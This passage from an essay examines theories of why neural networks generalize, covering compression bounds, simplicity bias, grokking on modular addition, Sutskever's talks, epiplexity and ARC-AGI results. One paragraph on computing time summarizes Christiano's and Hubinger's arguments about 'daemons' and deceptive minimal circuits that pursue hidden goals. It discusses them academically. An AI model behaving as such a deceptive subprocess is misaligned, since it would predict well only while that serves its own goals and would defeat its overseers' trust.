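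For compute-optimal language models, this is about 1 bit per weight. The resulting bounds for models with a billion weights are better than those from rounding to 4 bits, even if the rounding did no damage. Finding the right proposals would take far too long, but the bound requires only that the description exists, and Qiu and colleagues can calculate its length. The description is of the student, which imitates the teacher, so the bound doesn't cover the teacher.

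These results support the 2020 revision fairly well. A network with billions of weights can have a description short enough, relative to its data, to guarantee some generalization. But the results don't explain why the description is short, which is the part Sutskever left as "somehow". Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

### Networks that start out simple

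Perhaps most settings of the weights give simple functions even before training. Suppose that setting k bits of the weights correctly is enough to produce a function, whatever values the other bits take. A network with random weights then computes that function with a probability of at least 2^(−k), and listing the k bits describes the function. Functions with short descriptions of this kind should therefore appear much more often in random networks than functions that need every weight to be exactly right.

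Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, studied this with functions that turn seven bits into one. Random networks computed the same simple functions again and again, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, a billion random networks would almost certainly compute a billion different functions. Mingard and colleagues combined each function's frequency in random networks with how well it fits the training data. This is like Solomonoff's weighted vote, with the frequencies in place of the weights 2^(−length). The combination accurately predicted which functions networks reached after training by gradient descent.

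On this view, gradient descent matters mainly because it is fast, and drawing random networks until one fits the training data would give similar results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this might not take many draws when the target function is simple.

However, the preference depends on the network's starting weights and activation function. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by making the random starting weights larger, and the networks then generalized worse. In *Neural Redshift*, Damien Teney and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks with different activation functions, which determine how a unit responds to its total input. Networks with the popular ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise, computed simple functions even with large weights. With tanh or sine activations, larger weights produced more complex functions.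 *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions later networks with activation functions designed to favour complexity.

Simplicity bias is thus a property of particular designs, not of neural networks in general. That doesn't refute the explanation, since the designs in common use do have the bias. But researchers probably kept ReLU because it worked, so deep learning may work partly because of decades of trial and error by people rather than because of backpropagation.

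The data also matter, because no bias towards simplicity can help with random labels. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text before training GPT-2, their generalization bounds got worse, and the one for guessing the exact next token became vacuous.

### Learning to add modulo 113

Training itself can also favor some solutions over others, and the best-understood example is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of them, or about 3,830. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 38 comes after 37.

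One way to fit the training pairs is to store their answers. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and it does not cover the other pairs. A table for all pairs would take 87,000 bits. In Python, the rule is (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits. With 3,830 random training pairs, the bound for short programs limits the error of a 72-bit program to about 1.4%, at 99% confidence. For the table of training answers, the bound is about 4.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

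In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues report that a small transformer has memorized its training pairs after a few hundred steps but does not generalize until about step 100,000. Then its accuracy on new pairs rises quickly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network computes after the jump. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. To add two numbers a and b, it adds their angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For each k, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). It then adds up each answer's scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

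For 100 + 50, the correct answer makes a + b − c equal to 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1 for every k. The table shows the scores for k = 1 and k = 50, chosen here for illustration.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 89 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.030 |

With k = 1 alone, 37 is only slightly better than 38, and with k = 50 alone, 37 is only slightly better than 89. Using both values of k clearly separates 37, 38 and 89.

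DeMoss and colleagues tracked how much information the weights contained during training. At each point, they simplified the weights as much as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. When they compressed the weights without simplifying them first, the files were more than ten times as large, and their size hardly changed during training.

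Gradient descent settled on the table first, presumably because the table was easier to reach in small steps. A search for the shortest program would never have done so. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, then pushed the network on to the algorithm. Once a network fits its training pairs, the error causes little further change, but weight decay still favours any solution that fits them equally well with smaller weights. In the experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, networks trained without weight decay never generalized and their complexity stayed high, so the architecture's own preference for simple functions was not enough.

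This is a toy problem with an exact rule, but language models have to learn many facts that no rule can generate. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some from short formulas and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the ones from formulas. Patterns seem to need fewer bits than memorized facts, even when the same kind of network learns both.

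### When the simple rule is wrong

A preference for simple functions can also favour the wrong one. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Suppose also that a rule about the background takes 100 bits to describe, while a rule about the animals takes 2,000 bits but is always right. Correcting the background rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per photograph on average, so the animal rule gives a shorter total description only after about 6,600 photographs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that neural networks make this kind of switch, learning simple shortcuts from small data sets and more complex features from larger ones.

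*Sometimes less is more* reports that researchers have constructed noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn because their bias towards simple functions is so strong.

More data doesn't help if every cow in the training set stands on grass. The background rule is then both shorter and perfectly accurate, so compression gives no reason to prefer the other rule. Sutskever similarly said in the podcast that a network solves a problem "in the easiest way possible", so it won't learn to reason from a task that doesn't require reasoning.

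## What the account says about scale and generalization

Language models train by predicting the next token, but people use them to translate, answer questions and write code. An error bound for one task doesn't explain why training on that task should help with another. Sutskever addressed this problem in *An Observation on Generalization*, a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, has a guarantee with a three-line proof, but he knew of no satisfying equivalent for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. His proposed answer is also an argument for larger networks.

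### Prediction, compression and regret

Sutskever starts from the fact that a predictor is also a compressor. If a predictor gives the next symbol probability p, a coder can store that symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Conversely, a compressor gives some continuations of a file shorter codes than others, which amounts to predicting that those continuations are more likely.

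Now put two data sets, X and Y, into one file and compress it. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y, so

C(XY) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

where C is the compressed length. The difference between the two sides measures what the data sets share. If X is a huge collection of unlabelled text and Y is a small set of labelled examples, this gives a reason why learning X should help with Y.

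The error bound for short programs shows how much patterns found in X could help with labelling Y. Suppose a program for labelling Y takes 20,000 bits from scratch, but only 500 bits if it can call on those patterns. With 5,000 labelled examples, at 99% confidence, the bound on the error rate is about 280% for the longer program, which guarantees nothing, and about 7% for the shorter one. The bound applies to the shorter program because it holds for any programming language chosen before the labelled examples come in, including one with X built into it.

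*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, applies the same idea to fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on a new task. Generalization then depends on the number of bits needed to describe the adjustment, so a network that needs only a small change should generalize well.

The ideal compressor is the shortest program that outputs the data. For any computable compressor C,

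K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + K(C) + O(1),

where |C(x)| is the length of the compressed file, K(C) is the length of the shortest program for the compressor, and O(1) is a fixed number of bits. The proof is that a compressed file plus the code to unpack it is itself a program that outputs x. If somebody's compressor is 1 megabyte long and shrinks a data set to 1 gigabyte, the shortest program for that data set is at most about 1.001 gigabytes. Sutskever calls this low regret, because no other compressor could have done much better.

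The same inequality holds for K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y given access to X. Sutskever thought there was no good way yet to give a network this kind of access to a whole data set. But K(X,Y) equals K(X) + K(Y|X) up to a small logarithmic term, so compressing X and Y together is nearly as good. Ordinary training on a large mixed data set comes close to doing this.

In the last step of his account, Sutskever concluded that larger neural networks come closer to the ideal compressor and have less regret, because neural networks can run small programs and gradient descent searches among those programs.

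His evidence was a 2020 OpenAI project that trained transformers to predict the next pixel of an image. As their predictions improved, a simple linear classifier trained on their internal values also classified the images more accurately. The best unsupervised methods of the time still did somewhat better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Do larger networks approach the ideal?

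The pixel experiment supports the idea that learning to predict X helps with Y. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, that gradient descent approaches the shortest program as networks grow. No theorem proves that step, and a network can improve steadily while remaining far from the shortest program.

One can prove a weaker claim, that the best setting of a larger network's weights fits the data at least as well as the best setting of a smaller network's, because setting the extra weights to zero turns the larger network into the smaller one. But training might not find the best setting, and that setting might not have a short description.

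Sutskever used a similar argument to explain why new architectures rarely help much, because the old architecture can usually simulate the new one. He made an exception for transformers, since the recurrent networks before them had to store everything they had processed in a small internal state. This exception implies that the programs a network can run efficiently depend on its design as well as its size.

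Even a network that came very close to the ideal might do badly on the task people care about. Suppose the shortest program for X and Y together takes a trillion bits, of which Y accounts for 20,000. A compressor within 0.1% of the ideal could still use a billion extra bits, 50,000 times Y's share. Low regret on the whole file therefore doesn't guarantee low regret on Y. Networks usually do carry over what they learn, but the inequality doesn't explain why.

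In cryptography, the gap between what a trained network learns and the shortest program never closes. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a key of, say, 256 bits into a gigabyte of output that looks random. The shortest program for this output is at most a few kilobytes long. A network with the right key in its weights could also reproduce it, but no practical training method will find that network, because a method that did would break the cipher. Making the network a thousand times larger doesn't help. This isn't a practical worry, since nobody expects a language model to learn encrypted files, but it shows that the claim that larger networks get closer to the shortest program can't be true of all data. Sutskever's argument needs some account of which data the claim is true of.

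### Computing time and the order of the data

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, which *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* names as the theory's most notable limitation. Describing x and then y also takes the same number of bits as describing y and then x, up to a logarithmic term, but the order can matter a great deal to a learner with limited time. For example, if a file lists two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it.

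In the Q&A after the talk, Sutskever agreed that the order of the training data matters for neural networks. He explained that gradient descent is a weak search procedure, so features a network learns early tend to persist.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure for observers with limited computing time. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, take the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

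the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that such an observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random. The pseudorandom gigabyte has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy for any efficient observer, although its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

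Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so a program for any of them is very short, and Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

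They also trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer moves that might have led to it. With enough computation, models learned more structure from the second format (higher epiplexity), even though it was harder to predict (higher entropy). Some orderings also gave better results on new kinds of tasks despite a worse training loss.

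This is a problem for the 2023 argument, in which better compression of X is what helps with Y. Sutskever had noticed something similar. Networks that predict the next pixel seemed to develop more useful internal values than networks that fill in missing pieces. He guessed that filling in is too easy because the surroundings often reveal the answer. If so, it matters how hard the predictions are as well as how well the network compresses.

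The new measure makes a version of Sutskever's last step provable. The minimum total description length never rises when the time limit is relaxed, because every program that met the old limit still meets the new one. But this applies to the best program within the limit, and training may find a much worse one. Finzi and colleagues expect learned structure to grow with computation in typical cases, assuming that larger models need fewer examples and that increasing only model size or only data brings diminishing returns. They also found that more computation can sometimes reduce learned structure. An observer with enough time can predict a simple simulated world by running its rules, while one with less time may have to learn about the objects that emerge in it.

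Penalizing computing time has also come up in AI safety. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether the smallest circuit for a task would be free of what he called daemons, subprocesses with their own goals that predict well only as long as doing so serves those goals. He was fairly convinced that the short programs in Solomonoff induction could contain them, because Solomonoff induction doesn't limit running time and a short program can simulate almost anything. Every computing step adds to a circuit's size, so the smallest circuit seems to have no units left over for pursuing other goals. Evan Hubinger replied in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, even minimal circuits could be deceptive, since the smallest circuit for some tasks may work by searching for another algorithm, and that algorithm may have its own goals. Even if minimal circuits had no daemons, that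 would not show that trained networks are safe, because gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

*Deep Learning as Program Synthesis*, an essay by Zachary Furman (2026), defends a view close to Sutskever's. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because training searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts, which would make it a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. One of his main examples is the network that learned addition modulo 113. Another is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. In InceptionV1, the unit for dog heads takes input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognize wheels, faces and buildings.

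Furman also notes that different architectures trained on the same task often develop internal values that a simple linear formula can translate into one another. One would expect this if they learn similar algorithms, but it might also reflect biases shared by their training methods.

Furman acknowledges that such examples show that training can find algorithms, not that it usually does. He names two further gaps. The first is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. If you gradually change the weights of a network that runs one program into those of a network that runs another, there is no particular point where the program switches, so it is unclear what it means for a network to contain a program at all.

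The other gap is that even the faster known versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time, and nobody has explained why gradient descent would manage something similar in far less time. Furman suspects that the answer involves weights that can change without affecting the output. For example, a unit that never fires makes a network behave like a smaller one. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies this kind of redundancy, but its classical results apply to Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights, and not to gradient descent.

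A commenter on the essay objected that a trained network is itself a program, and that all parameter settings of one architecture have the same length in bits, so the claim should be about simple functions instead of short programs. Furman answered that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, so the mechanism matters too. Both points seem right, since generalization depends on the function a network computes, while the path of gradient descent depends on the mechanism that computes it.

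The same reader doubted that a universal preference for simplicity could fully explain why networks generalize, because how well they generalize also depends on their architecture. The experiments with different activation functions support this doubt.

A reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab thought the thesis was nearly trivial, since fitting any curve to data could count as finding a program. Furman replied that polynomial regression searches only a narrow class of functions, while deep networks can express almost any efficient computation and somehow find good ones. This answers the objection, but the hypothesis would be much stronger if it predicted which programs training will find.

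Furman agrees that gradient descent won't find every short program. Parities and pseudorandom functions are easy for an ideal Bayesian learner but hard for gradient descent. What a network learns early can also change what it learns later, which does not happen to the ideal learner. So "something like Solomonoff induction" can only apply to programs that training can reach step by step. Sutskever's claim about circuits needed the same condition.

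### Learning from little data

One commenter on Furman's essay asked whether deep learning works only because laboratories could afford exponentially more computation. Sutskever had voiced a related doubt a few months earlier, in November 2025, when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while models need far more data. Models can also do very well on tests yet make baffling mistakes in ordinary use, such as bringing back one bug in a program while fixing another. Sutskever did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and expected progress to depend on new research ideas again.

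Solomonoff's weighted vote, the theory's ideal learner, makes few mistakes when the rule is simple, so it needs very little data in such cases. If people learn from far fewer examples than networks do, then networks are a long way from the ideal, which doesn't contradict the theory.

The 2023 talk claimed that larger networks come closer to the ideal, but it did not say how quickly. This weakens the argument for scale. If a hundredfold increase in size closes only a small part of the gap, the claim may be true and still be a poor guide to what to build.

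It is also hard to make a fair comparison with people. In the notation of the talk, a teenager learns to drive (Y) with the help of everything learned since birth and whatever evolution supplied (X). The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, far less than the training text of a large language model. But it is the product of a very long search, and a short description can be extremely useful if the search for it has already been done. Sutskever thought that evolution could explain much of our skill at seeing and moving. It is less likely to explain our skill at mathematics and programming, which are too recent, and he took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning.

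The error bounds apply only to new cases from the same source as the training data. When a model passes a test and then makes baffling mistakes in practice, the new cases usually come from a different source. Neither the 2018 lecture nor the 2023 talk included a guarantee for such cases.

### Solving puzzles by compression

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested how much compression can achieve with almost no data. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

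Their system, CompressARC, trains a new network from random weights on each puzzle alone. The network has only about 76,000 weights. It generates the puzzle's grids from a set of adjustable inputs with random noise added, much as Hinton and van Camp added noise to weights. Training minimizes an estimate of the total description length, which is the information in those inputs plus the bits needed to correct wrong cells in the known grids. Training doesn't use the missing answer, so the network's output for that grid is the predicted answer.

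CompressARC solved 34.75% of the public training puzzles and 20% of the harder evaluation puzzles, with about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved about 4% of the more difficult ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

These scores are low by current standards, but they are striking because the system had seen no other puzzle before each attempt. They are good evidence that a search for short descriptions can generalize from two or three examples, but they are not evidence for scale, because the network is tiny. The system also relies on human knowledge that isn't counted in the description length. Liao and Gu designed the architecture to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle rotated or mirrored grids alike.

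Large pretrained models have since gone much further. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published the same month, he reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

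The benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so these scores suggest that the best models can work out unfamiliar games from limited experience. If so, Sutskever's 2025 remark can't mean that models are unable to learn quickly once in use.

The scores don't show that models need as little data overall as people do. CompressARC had almost no X, whereas these models had an enormous one, and we can't tell from their scores how much of it resembled the games. GPT-6.2 Astra's two results also differ by almost 30 points, which suggests that the test setup matters a great deal. A test of whether models learn as efficiently as people would have to count the training data as well as the actions, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions.
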